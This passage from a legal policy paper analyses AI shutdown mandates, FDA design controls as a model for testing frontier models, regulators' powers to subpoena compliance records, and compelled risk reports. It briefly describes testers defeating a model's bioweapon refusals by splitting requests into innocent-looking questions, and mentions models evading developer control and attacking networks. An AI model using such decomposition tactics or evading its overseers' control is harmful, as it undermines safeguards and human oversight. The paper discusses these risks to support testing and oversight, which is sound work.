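An order to shut down a model raises a separate problem because it affects users as well as the developer. If DHS turned off a widely used model, people could not use it to draft a letter to a legislator or research an article. A CALEA wiretap lets the conversation continue, so the wiretap cases offer little guidance.

Two Supreme Court decisions are closer precedents for an AI shutdown requirement. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court allowed New York to close an adult bookstore because customers were using it for prostitution. The closure stopped book sales, but the state was responding to conduct unrelated to the books. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court upheld a law that would ban the video app in the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, used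 intermediate scrutiny, and accepted the government's aim of keeping Americans' data from China.

An order to stop a model that was attacking computer networks would fit *Arcara* well. The case for a shutdown would be weaker if the supposed loss of control were a chatbot making political statements its developer had not intended. DHS would then be acting because of what the model said, and a court might apply strict scrutiny.

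The bill is most open to attack where it requires a company to be able to suspend any account that DHS identifies as posing a risk of violating the law or even the company's terms of service. If those terms prohibit political campaigning, DHS could identify a critic of the government as a violator and press the company to suspend her. The Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech they dislike. The bill's appeal procedure is for companies, so the suspended user would have to find another way to sue.

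CALEA also offers a better model for who should authorize the use of a capability. Police ordinarily need a judge's approval before a wiretap begins. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, DHS would issue the order itself, and the company would first have to appeal to DHS. The order would stay in force during the appeal, and the company would lose if DHS did not answer within five days. Speed matters if a model is causing deaths, and federal wiretap law already allows for emergencies by letting police begin some taps at once and apply to a judge within 48 hours. Congress could require DHS to do the same after an emergency shutdown, and to get a judge's approval before suspending an individual user.

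## Design files and testing records: medical device software

For almost 30 years, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) design controls have required makers of medical devices to plan, test and document their products, including the software. Apple argued in 2016 that writing software is a form of expression, and some AI developers argue the same now. If they are right, the design controls regulate expression. Pharmacies and a drug salesman have won free-speech cases against the government, but those cases were about what they could say to customers. No reported decision seems to address whether design controls compel speech.

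### A rule about how companies design

FDA's first manufacturing rules for devices, issued in 1978, covered how factories built products but largely not whether the designs were sound. Tartal's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a set of FDA training slides, cites a study finding that adequate design controls might have prevented 44% of voluntary recalls between 1983 and 1989. Congress authorized such controls in 1990, and FDA's rule, 21 C.F.R. 820.30, took effect in June 1997. It applied to moderate-risk and high-risk devices (classes II and III) and to a few low-risk ones, including any automated with software.

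On February 2, 2026, the Quality Management System Regulation replaced that text. It adopts ISO 13485, an international standard that many other countries' regulators already used. In *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), FDA called the old and new requirements "substantially similar" and estimated that the change would save about $532 million a year, mainly because companies would no longer have to satisfy both. But inspectors may now read a company's internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rule exempted, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026). FDA reasons that companies already show these records to other regulators.

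Both versions require a company to have procedures and prove that it followed them, but neither specifies how to design a particular device. Under the current text in eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), a device is legally "adulterated" if its maker fails to comply, so FDA can act before anyone finds a defect.

### One dose calculator, from plan to file

Suppose a company is building a phone app that suggests how much insulin a person with diabetes should take before a meal. One user is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate and needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams, or 6 units. Her blood sugar is 200, which is 100 above her target, and each unit lowers it by 50, so she needs 2 more. Three units from an earlier dose are still working. The app should suggest 6 + 2 − 3 = 5 units. If it ignored the earlier dose, it would suggest 8 units, which could make her blood sugar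 dangerously low.

| Step | What the company does | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Sets the stages of the work, assigns responsibility and starts a list of hazards | Design plan and risk file |
| Inputs | Turns "help users choose a dose" into testable requirements, such as subtracting active insulin | Approved requirements |
| Outputs | Writes the code and designs the screens | Code, specifications and criteria for passing |
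| Review | Has a team compare the results with the requirements | Date, participants, findings and actions |
| Verification | Runs the code on cases with known answers | Test methods and results |
| Validation | Watches people with diabetes use the finished app | Study plan and results |
| Transfer | Checks that the version it releases is the version it tested | Release record |
| Changes | Tests and approves a new rounding rule before releasing it | Reasons, effects and approval |

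Inputs must be complete, testable and consistent with each other. Tartal gives the example of a portable device whose specified weight mixes two units, "3 lb ± 1 kg". A similar mistake in the calculator could be fatal. American meters report blood sugar in milligrams per deciliter, but many foreign ones use millimoles per liter, and a reading of 10 on those meters equals 180 on an American one.

Verification checks that the software meets its specification, and validation checks that software built to that specification meets users' needs. The app might pass every verification test and still fail when patients try it. Some users, for instance, might type their blood sugar into the carbohydrate box as well as the correct one. The user in the earlier example would then enter 200 twice, and the app would suggest 20 + 2 − 3 = 19 units instead of 5, even though the code met its specification.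 The company would have to add a requirement, such as a warning about implausibly large meals, and test again.

Reviewers can also catch such mistakes. The old rule, *Design controls* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), required at least one reviewer who was not directly responsible for the stage under review. ISO 13485 requires representatives of the functions involved and other specialists, but doesn't expressly require an independent reviewer.

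The company gathers these records, or references to them, in a design and development file, which the old rule called the design history file. FDA inspectors can read the file, but the company does not publish it. The company can mark records as confidential to help FDA decide what the agency may release. Much of the file is factual, but the company must also judge how serious each hazard is and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Design controls therefore compel some written opinions, as AI risk assessments do.

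### Cybersecurity and changes after release

In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. A company seeking FDA's permission to sell such a device must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, including how it will coordinate their disclosure. It must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, issue patches, and give FDA a software bill of materials, which lists every component in the software.

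FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which is nonbinding guidance, interprets the law broadly and counts a device with a USB port as able to connect to the internet. FDA asks companies for reports of penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. Each report should describe the test's scope, duration and results, and how independent the testers were from the developers. If the company hired outside testers, it should submit their original report and explain why it left any problem unfixed. An AI developer could describe its own outside evaluations in the same way. The guidance also recommends giving users the component list and security instructions, so some information reaches people outside FDA, mainly those who need it to operate the device safely.

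Software changes more often than most devices, and a company normally needs a new FDA review before making a significant change. The same 2022 law lets FDA approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under guidance that FDA finalized in December 2024, a plan for an AI-enabled device describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks.

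Suppose the calculator uses machine learning to estimate how each user responds to insulin. An approved plan might let the company retrain the model twice a year if its average error stays at or below 0.5 units in every age group. The company could then release a new version with an error of 0.4 units in every group without another submission. If the error rose to 0.7 units among teenagers, the company would have to hold that version back or ask FDA to review it.

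The test plan commits the company to a passing score before it sees the results. California's SB 53, by contrast, lets a developer revise its framework and publish the change up to 30 days later. A state could borrow FDA's method by requiring developers to file their thresholds before testing a model, and to file any change, with reasons, before releasing the model.

### The cases about promotion

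The leading free-speech ruling against FDA's rules is *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002). Pharmacists sometimes mix, or "compound", a drug for a particular patient, for instance to leave out an ingredient the patient is allergic to. In 1997 Congress exempted compounded drugs from FDA approval, but only if pharmacies did not advertise particular ones. A group of pharmacies sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the advertising limits 5–4.

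The Court applied the *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech. It accepted that the government had an important interest in preventing pharmacies from becoming unapproved drug factories, but said the government could have limited production directly, for example by banning commercial-scale equipment or capping sales to other states. "Regulating speech must be a last—not first—resort," the Court wrote. The alternatives it listed regulate the making of a product, as design controls do, so the ruling gives design controls some support.

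In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, voted two to one to overturn the conviction of Alfred Caronia, a drug salesman. He had promoted Xyrem, which was approved for people with narcolepsy, for other conditions such as chronic pain. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for unapproved uses, but the government treated promoting those uses as part of the crime of misbranding. Caronia was recorded describing unapproved uses to a doctor who was working with investigators, and a jury convicted him of conspiracy. The Second Circuit held that the government could not prosecute drug companies or their representatives merely for truthful speech promoting a lawful use of an approved drug. The dissenting judge warned that companies might seek approval for one use and then promote many others without proving that the drug worked for them.

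FDA needs to know what a company claims about a product because those claims help show its intended use, and therefore what the company must test. The Second Circuit assumed that prosecutors might be able to use speech as evidence of intended use, but found that they had prosecuted Caronia for the speech itself. In *Whitaker v. Thompson* (2004), the D.C. Circuit allowed FDA to use claims about a dietary supplement as evidence that the product was a drug. A company that argues FDA is punishing its speech could therefore lose if FDA is using its statements only to decide which safety rules apply.

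The line fell between promotion and design for legal and commercial reasons. The advertising ban and the misbranding prosecution stopped sellers from giving information to people who might act on it, and the commercial-speech cases protect that kind of communication. Design controls don't restrict what a company says about its engineering, and the required records are mostly seen only by the company and the regulator. Companies also had less reason to sue over design controls. A right to promote new uses can be worth billions of dollars, but a company that defeated design controls in court would still need most of the same records to sell its devices in countries that use ISO 13485.

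### Software that only informs a doctor

The closest free-speech dispute about software concerns which programs FDA regulates at all. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, provided it meets four conditions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) gives the first, that the software must not analyze medical images or signals. The software must also work with medical information, support a health professional's decision, and let her check the basis for its recommendations so that she does not rely mainly on them.

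An insulin calculator for hospital doctors could meet these conditions if it showed its formula and the patient's numbers. The phone app could not, because its users are patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* confirms that software for patients can still be a device.

In 2023 Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, petitioned FDA to withdraw its guidance on the exemption (McCarty 2023, *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*). She argued that the guidance kept doctors from fully disclosing important health information to patients like her (FDAnews, *Petitioner Says FDA's Clinical Decision Software Guidance Violates First Amendment*). She objected to FDA's control over what doctors could learn from software and pass on, not to the records software makers must keep.

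In January 2025, FDA denied a petition against its guidance on clinical decision support software, but a year later it relaxed some of the positions it had defended, as Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* notes. For example, FDA had treated software that gives a single recommendation as a device. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), it now intends not to enforce the rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate. Neither account mentions the First Amendment as a reason for the change.

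### Testing a frontier model like a device

The steps in design control fit frontier model testing well. Suppose a developer decides that its model must not help anyone make a biological weapon. As a design input, it could require the model to refuse at least 990 of 1,000 test requests for such help. In verification, the model might refuse 995. In validation, skilled testers would act like real attackers, and might get answers to 300 of the requests by splitting them into innocent-looking questions. The developer would then know that its requirement was inadequate. A state that required developers to test for named dangers and keep the results could fairly compare those records with a design file, and defend the recordkeeping as incidental to making a product.

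The comparison is weaker because a general model has no single intended use. The calculator's designers know that 5 units is the right answer, but nobody can list the right answers for a system that writes poems, leases and computer code. The AI laws partly avoid this problem by covering only catastrophic risks, since a risk analysis can start from a hazard instead of a use. Even then, developers have no accepted standard for how much risk is too much.

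FDA also reviews many devices before they can be sold, and its *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) notes that design documents are often a necessary part of the application. Because FDA can keep an unsafe device off the market, the documents clearly serve the regulation of a product. The state AI laws require no such approval. This weakens the comparison, but it also means states avoid a different objection, that requiring a license to release a text-producing model is a prior restraint (a rule requiring government permission before someone speaks).

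FDA's nearest equivalent to California's transparency report is the summary that makers of many moderate-risk devices include in their applications. It describes the testing, and FDA publishes it. Instead of writing a summary, a company may promise to give safety information to anyone who asks. These summaries are a useful precedent for publishing test results, but each accompanies a request for permission to sell a device for a stated use. A transparency report must summarize the risk of catastrophe, and the developer, not the regulator, must publish it.

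The decision-support exemption depends on a trained reader who can check the software's reasoning. Developers could cite it as a sign that Congress saw less need to regulate software that only informs people, and that would be a fair point about a model that explains its sources to a doctor. But most users of a general model can't check its reasoning, and a model that attacks a computer network on its own has no reader. A duty to test whether a model can evade its developer's control is therefore closer to device testing than one to test what it will tell people about pathogens.

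## How far regulators may go in demanding compliance documents

FDA inspectors can open a device maker's design file, and NRC inspectors can read a nuclear plant's procedures. A state that wants to know whether a frontier developer follows its own framework needs similar access, because the published documents contain only the developer's account. Three constitutional amendments limit what the state can demand. The Fifth protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves, the Fourth prohibits unreasonable searches, and the First can protect some information even if only officials will see it.

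### Self-incrimination and required records

Under the required records doctrine, the privilege against self-incrimination does not protect records that a regulatory scheme requires someone to keep. The doctrine comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Shapiro v. United States* (1948). Shapiro was a fruit and produce wholesaler subject to wartime price controls. In September 1944 the federal price administrator subpoenaed his invoices, ledgers and inventory records. Shapiro claimed the privilege but handed them over, and he was convicted of tie-in sales, in which a seller makes customers buy one product to get another.

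The Supreme Court upheld Shapiro's conviction by five votes to four. It reasoned that a valid regulation required him to keep the records, that they were plainly relevant to price control, and that they recorded sales he could make only because he had a license. Justice Frankfurter objected in dissent that this reasoning covered any record Congress could require people to keep in running their affairs.

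In January 1968 the Court set limits in three cases that it decided on the same day. *Grosso v. United States* restated the doctrine as a three-part test:

- the government's purpose must be essentially regulatory;
- the records must be of a kind that the regulated person customarily keeps;
- the records must have "public aspects" that make them comparable to public documents.

Grosso and the defendant in *Marchetti v. United States* were both gamblers. Federal tax law required gamblers to register and pay special taxes when gambling was a crime in nearly every state, and the tax authorities shared what they learned with prosecutors. The Court held that both men could refuse to comply. In *Haynes v. United States*, it overturned a conviction for possessing an unregistered firearm because the duty to register fell mainly on people who had already broken the gun laws.

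Training a frontier model is legal, and developers save their test results for their own use, so a demand for those results would look much more like the one in *Shapiro*. But this test would not apply to a large developer, because corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination. The Court established that in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), reasoning that the state creates corporations and may therefore check whether they have abused their powers.

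In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court applied the rule to a man who ran two companies and owned all their shares. He had to hand over their records even if doing so would incriminate him, although prosecutors could not tell a jury that he had handed them over. An AI researcher could therefore refuse to answer questions about a test if her answers might incriminate her, but she could not withhold the company's test log.

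### Warrants, surprise inspections and subpoenas

Companies have Fourth Amendment rights. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), an electrical and plumbing contractor in Idaho turned away an OSHA inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court held that OSHA needs a warrant if the owner refuses entry. The agency can get one without evidence of a violation by showing a judge that it chose the business under a general inspection plan based on neutral criteria.

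Closely regulated industries, whose owners know that inspectors will come, are an exception to the warrant requirement. *New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned a Brooklyn junkyard, allows warrantless inspections in these industries on three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must make inspections regular and predictable enough to substitute for a warrant.

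The U.S. Supreme Court read that exception narrowly in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, car and method of payment, among other details, and to keep the records for 90 days. An operator who refused to show them to a police officer on request could go to jail for up to six months and pay a $1,000 fine. Five justices struck down the inspection rule because operators had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty. Even if police had searched a hotel ten times a day for three months and found nothing, its owner could not refuse the next search without risking those penalties.

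Los Angeles argued that hotels were closely regulated. The majority replied that in 45 years the Court had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It added that the ordinance would fail the *Burger* conditions anyway. Police could prevent tampering by getting a warrant without notifying the hotel, and nothing in the ordinance limited which hotels they searched or how often, whereas the mining law required at least four inspections a year of underground mines. Justice Scalia, in dissent, thought a quick look through a guest register was reasonable. Little noted in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required* that the Court appeared to be restricting its earlier doctrine on closely regulated industries.

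*Patel* leaves regulators an easy way to get documents. An official can issue an administrative subpoena, usually a simple form, without probable cause to believe that anyone broke a rule. If the recipient objects, a judge or another neutral official reviews the demand before any penalty. The majority cited a 2002 Justice Department count of about 335 such subpoena powers in the federal government alone. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the registers, and the Court said its ruling did not call that duty into question.

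Courts apply a loose test to agency subpoenas. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court let the FTC order salt producers to report on how they were complying with an earlier order. It held that an agency may investigate merely because it wants assurance that a company is obeying the law, as long as its demand is within its authority, reasonably definite and reasonably relevant. In *Donovan v. Lone Steer, Inc.* (1984), the Court upheld a subpoena that a Labor Department official had served in the lobby of a motel and restaurant to get its payroll and sales records. The official did not need a warrant because the business could challenge the subpoena in court before it faced a penalty.

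### Why a confidential filing can still burden the First Amendment

The courts in *Sindel* and *Full Value* gave weight to the fact that only the government would read the information. A case about charities shows that this is not always enough for a disclosure rule to be upheld. Charities that raise money in California must register with the Attorney General and renew each year. To renew, a charity had to submit a copy of its federal tax return, including Schedule B, which lists the names and addresses of major donors, generally those who gave more than $5,000 in a year. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which promotes free markets, and the Thomas More Law Center, a conservative religious-liberty firm, withheld their donors' names.

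For years the state did little about such omissions. It began enforcing the rule vigorously in 2010 and later threatened to suspend the two charities' registrations and fine their officers. The charities sued, and at trial they showed that supporters and staff had received threats and that the state had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 confidential Schedule Bs on its website. An expert witness found that he could open hundreds of thousands of confidential files by changing one digit in a web address. The trial judge found no concrete instance in which collecting a Schedule B before an investigation had helped the state's enforcement.

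In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court struck down California's donor disclosure requirement for all charities. The Court applied exacting scrutiny and held that a disclosure rule must be narrowly tailored, though it need not be the least restrictive option. It accepted that preventing charity fraud was important but found "a dramatic mismatch" between that aim and the rule. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, and the state needed donor information in only a few cases that began with a complaint. In those cases it could have sent a subpoena or an audit letter, but it had not considered these alternatives. Its witnesses also failed to show that a targeted request would lead charities to destroy evidence.

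The Court concluded that California wanted donors' names mainly to make administration easier, which did not justify demanding them. Neither a promise of confidentiality nor the fact that the federal tax authorities already had the names changed that conclusion. Each new demand could deter people from giving.

The six justices in the majority disagreed about when exacting scrutiny applies. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, noted that only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett endorsed the part of the opinion on the choice of standard. Justice Thomas preferred strict scrutiny, and Justices Alito and Gorsuch left the choice open because the rule failed either test. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, said the ruling "marks reporting and disclosure requirements with a bull's-eye," as quoted by FindLaw, and objected that the majority no longer required proof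 that disclosure would harm anyone.

That warning is probably too broad for safety records. The Court was protecting people who join or support advocacy groups, and a test score does not identify donors. It did not decide whether requiring a company to describe its own product burdens speech. Still, *Bonta* weakens the claim that a report to officials can never raise a First Amendment problem, so a state should not rely on confidentiality alone to defend a reporting requirement.

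It also shows what evidence a state should collect. About a dozen companies meet the Illinois thresholds, so an AI reporting duty is far less of a dragnet than one covering 60,000 charities. California would have a stronger case if its officials could show that they read the confidential risk summaries and acted on some of them. They also need to keep the summaries secure, since a leak could help someone misuse a model.

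### Challenging a subpoena before anyone enforces it

*Bonta* encouraged states to replace blanket filings with targeted demands, but the Court has since made those demands easier to challenge too. In 2023 New Jersey's Attorney General investigated First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious nonprofit that opposes abortion and counsels pregnant women, on suspicion that its websites misled clients and donors. A subpoena demanded information including donors' names, phone numbers, addresses and employers.

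According to Oyez's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Platkin*, a state judge declined to quash the subpoena but did not yet order First Choice to produce anything. He told the parties to negotiate, left the constitutional arguments for later and limited the donor request to people who had given through two websites. First Choice had also sued in federal court, where the trial judge and the Third Circuit held that its claim was premature.

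In April 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, renamed after a new attorney general took office. Justice Gorsuch wrote that a demand for donors' names causes an injury "when it is made and for as long as it remains outstanding" (quoted in Courthouse News, *Justices give crisis pregnancy center leg up against New Jersey*). Donors may stay away as soon as they hear of the demand. The subpoena commanded compliance and threatened contempt, although New Jersey had argued that it had no effect until a court enforced it.

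*First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* concerns standing, the right to bring a case to federal court. The Court did not decide whether the subpoena violated the First Amendment, according to King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026). The firm does not think every subpoena is now open to immediate challenge, but it expects companies to have more leverage when a demand involves protected activity.

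For technology companies, *First Choice* may matter most in cases like *Twitter v. Paxton*. Soon after Twitter banned Donald Trump, Texas's attorney general demanded records of how the company moderated content. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, held that Twitter had sued too early, partly because Texas had not yet gone to court to enforce the demand. That reasoning now looks much weaker, although Twitter claimed that Texas had retaliated against its speech, and *First Choice* was about donors.

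### A demand for test results and an auditor's notes

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add safeguards before releasing any model that completes more than 25 of its 50 cyberattack tests. In 2028 it releases a model without added safeguards and reports that the model stayed within the limit. An employee tells the state's attorney general that the model completed 31. The state asks the developer for the unpublished results of all 50 tests, and asks the developer's outside auditor for its working papers, the notes and evidence behind the audit.

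| Objection | Test results held by the developer | Working papers held by the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Self-incrimination (Fifth Amendment) | Not available to a corporation | Not available to an audit firm |
| Unreasonable search (Fourth Amendment) | Available, but likely to fail | Available to the auditor and likely to fail; probably not available to the developer |
| Compelled speech (First Amendment) | Weak, because the results already exist | Weak, for the same reason |
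| Association (First Amendment) | Weak, unless the files reveal supporters of a cause | Weak, with the same exception |

The Fourth Amendment objection would fail because the request is definite and would show directly whether the developer had broken its promise. The developer could much more easily get a court to narrow a demand for every e-mail about safety since the company's founding. It could also ask the judge to keep the results confidential, which would protect its trade secrets but would not stop officials from reading the results.

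An AI developer's outside auditor would have little basis for withholding documents from a regulator. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to let an accounting firm withhold working papers from the tax authorities, because an auditor of public companies owes a duty to the public as well as to the client. The developer probably could not object to a demand for the auditor's records either. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer has no Fourth Amendment interest in the bank's records of his account.

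A self-employed auditor is a possible exception because she has a personal privilege against self-incrimination. She might claim it if her own papers suggested that she had knowingly approved a false report. The state would then rely on *Grosso*, and would have a stronger case if the law required auditors to keep such papers.

The state laws differ in what they would add to a subpoena. In California, the Attorney General could ask for any scores the developer had redacted from its published documents, because SB 53 requires it to keep the full versions. That duty does not cover raw results that were never in those documents. To get them, he would have to use his general power to subpoena records, and the developer could object to a judge before it had to comply. In California, as in New York, an auditor's working papers would exist only if the developer had voluntarily hired an auditor.

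New York's Department of Financial Services could try to write a rule requiring developers to keep raw test results and produce them on request. Under *Patel*, such a rule should let a developer contest a request before any fine.

Of the three, only Illinois has a law that would ensure there is an auditor to ask for documents. But the state receives only a redacted report, so the Attorney General would still need a subpoena for the rest. The auditor's papers might also lack detail because of the limits on copying a developer's files. If Illinois wants usable evidence, it could require auditors to record which test results they checked and what they found.

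The association claim could become strong if the state also asked which advocacy groups the developer had funded to oppose AI regulation. The answer would reveal political association and have little to do with the 50 cyberattack tests. The developer could sue in federal court immediately, and the groups could raise their donors' rights as First Choice did. The state would have to satisfy at least exacting scrutiny for that part of the subpoena.

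### If a state wanted surprise inspections

No court has listed AI development as a closely regulated industry. A law that let officials enter a laboratory, read its files and immediately fine anyone who refused would probably fail under *Patel*. States with AI laws could plausibly argue for adding the industry to the list, because the *Patel* majority stressed that hotels are not "intrinsically dangerous," and the states' AI statutes are written around the possibility that a model could kill more than 50 people.

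The lack of a long regulatory history would count against the states, though perhaps not decisively. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case, the Court said that a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power should not escape warrantless inspection just because its rules were recent. But nuclear plants had detailed federal rules and licenses by then. The three AI laws let developers set their own thresholds, and none creates a schedule of government inspections. A court would probably find that too little regulation for an owner to expect inspections. Even if it didn't, the laws would fail *Burger*'s requirement of regularity.

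A state loses little by having to subpoena documents, because it gets the same files a few weeks later. If it feared that a developer would delete them, it could ask a judge for a warrant without warning the company. The limit matters more for testing, since a subpoena for records does not let a state's experts run their own attacks on an unreleased model. Requiring that access would resemble a physical inspection, so a legislature would be wise to provide for a warrant or a hearing first and to specify what the experts may test.

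## Publishing risk reports: where courts have found compelled speech

States can usually subpoena records a company already has. They have had more trouble ordering companies to write something new about risk, particularly for the public to read. Businesses rarely brought free-speech challenges to internal compliance programs, but they have repeatedly sued over risk reports and have often won. The most important rulings come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which decided four of these cases between August 2024 and November 2026 and had a fifth pending at the end of that month. Its rulings bind federal trial courts in California but not in New York or Illinois.

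### Judging what could harm children

In 2022 California passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which covers online services that people under 18 are likely to use. Before launching a new service, a business had to write a data protection impact assessment that addressed, among other things, whether the design could expose children to harmful content and whether the algorithms or advertising could hurt them. If the business found a risk, it had to make a timed plan to reduce that risk before children could use the service. The business did not have to publish the assessment, but it had to give the Attorney General a copy within five business days of a request, and the Attorney General had to keep it confidential.

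Suppose a company wants to open a forum where teenagers discuss fitness. Some users will recommend strict diets. The company would have to decide whether those posts could harm a 13-year-old, write down its answer and plan how to keep her from seeing them.

In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Milan Smith wrote for a unanimous panel that this duty compelled speech because it required businesses to form and state opinions about harm to children. It also enlisted them to restrict lawful posts for the state. The panel refused to treat the required opinions as commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. California lost because it could have tried measures that burden speech less, such as encouraging voluntary content filters, educating parents and enforcing existing criminal laws. Keeping the reports confidential did not change the result, because the First Amendment can apply even when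 only the government receives the information, as the panel noted, citing the charity-donor case *Americans for Prosperity Foundation*.

The ruling could have threatened all the privacy laws that require companies to assess how they handle personal data. But the panel distinguished California's ordinary privacy rules, which make some companies count and report the privacy requests they receive, because those reports are purely factual. It added that a duty to measure certain types of risk and disclose them to the government "might not create a problem". The children's assessment was different because the risk was exposure to speech the state disfavored. The panel's remark about measuring risk was not needed to decide the case, but it is the most useful sentence in these rulings for a state that wants a confidential assessment of, say, whether a model can break into computer networks.

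The panel upheld the injunction against the assessment duty and told the trial court to reconsider most of the rest of the act. The trial judge then blocked the act a second time. A new panel heard California's appeal in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *SCOTUS Precedent Shades California's Internet Safety Injunction* (2026).

### Describing content moderation in the state's categories

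Three weeks after *NetChoice*, the same three judges ruled on another California law, AB 587, in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The law required large social media companies to send a report twice a year to the Attorney General, who published it. Each company had to say how its terms of service defined and dealt with several categories of content. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* lists them as hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalization, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference. The company also had to give statistics on the posts it had flagged in each category.

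X, formerly Twitter, argued that the law forced it to take positions on political disputes. The trial judge upheld the reporting requirement under *Zauderer*, the lenient test for factual commercial disclosures. California's argument was reasonable, since a company's policies are facts about the company, and the law did not require X to change its policies or adopt the state's definitions.

The Ninth Circuit reversed, reasoning that a company reporting under these headings had to describe its practices in the state's terms and so imply a view about how to treat each kind of speech. A company that deliberately has no policy on "misinformation", for example, would have to say so under a heading that suggests it ought to have one. The panel held that the reports were noncommercial speech and that requiring them probably failed strict scrutiny, because the duty went further than transparency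 required.

Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the panel suggested a state could still require a company to disclose its terms of service and existing moderation policies. The company would then publish rules it had written for its own purposes, without sorting them into the legislature's categories. In February 2025 California settled the case and agreed not to enforce the part of the law that X had challenged.

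### Explaining a price increase

The next case concerned a 2018 Oregon law that required drug manufacturers to report to the state when they raised the price of certain drugs by 10% or more in a year. A manufacturer had to explain what contributed to the increase and report figures such as its manufacturing and marketing costs, its profit on the drug and the prices paid abroad. The state published what it received, except for trade secrets, and it could publish even those if the public interest required it.

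The manufacturers' trade association, PhRMA, persuaded a trial judge that the law violated the First Amendment. A two-judge majority reversed him in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). Judge Lucy Koh's majority opinion classed the reports as commercial speech and upheld the reporting requirement under intermediate scrutiny. PhRMA's task was harder because it challenged the law on its face, meaning in general rather than as applied to one drug.

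The manufacturers also claimed that publishing trade secrets would take their property without payment. All three judges rejected that claim as a challenge to the law on its face, but they disagreed about speech. According to the court's summary (Ninth Circuit, 2025), Judge Carlos Bea thought that the duty to disclose pricing strategy compelled noncommercial speech.

Bea had a point, because a company's reasons for raising a price are partly its interpretation of its own behavior. A manufacturer might attribute a 15% rise to research costs when its critics would attribute it to a lack of competitors. But the company chose the price and knows why, and the Fifth Circuit treated a company's reasons for buying back its shares as facts about the company. A report on a drug's price is also much more closely connected to a sale than an opinion about dangerous posts is.

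The association asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case. Elon Musk's AI company xAI (2026), which had its own case pending in the Ninth Circuit, filed a supporting brief arguing that that court's approach had "no limiting principle".

### Three climate duties, two outcomes

In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit reached different conclusions about three climate reporting duties, which makes the case the best evidence of what the court objects to. The duties come from two California laws that Governor Newsom signed in October 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. The court estimated that the first law covers about 1,971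 companies and the second about 2,675, according to the Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

SB 253 divides emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers sources the company owns or controls, Scope 2 covers the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers everything else along its chain of suppliers and customers. For example, if a grocery chain's trucks burn 1 million gallons of diesel a year, and each gallon releases about 10 kilograms of carbon dioxide, the chain reports roughly 10,000 metric tons for its trucks under Scope 1. It calculates Scope 2 mainly from its electricity bills.

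Scope 3 would include emissions from the cattle that became the chain's beef and from the gas its customers burn to cook it. The chain could ask its ranchers for figures, though many will not have measured their emissions. Otherwise it could multiply the pounds of beef it sold by an industry average for emissions per pound. If that average were twice the true figure for its own ranchers, the chain would report twice the emissions its cattle caused.

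SB 261 has a different requirement. The grocery chain would have to describe how climate change might affect its business and how its strategy responds. The effects might include drought that raises the price of beef, new taxes on methane, or customers who turn against a company that sells so much beef. The law uses a framework that the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures wrote for investors.

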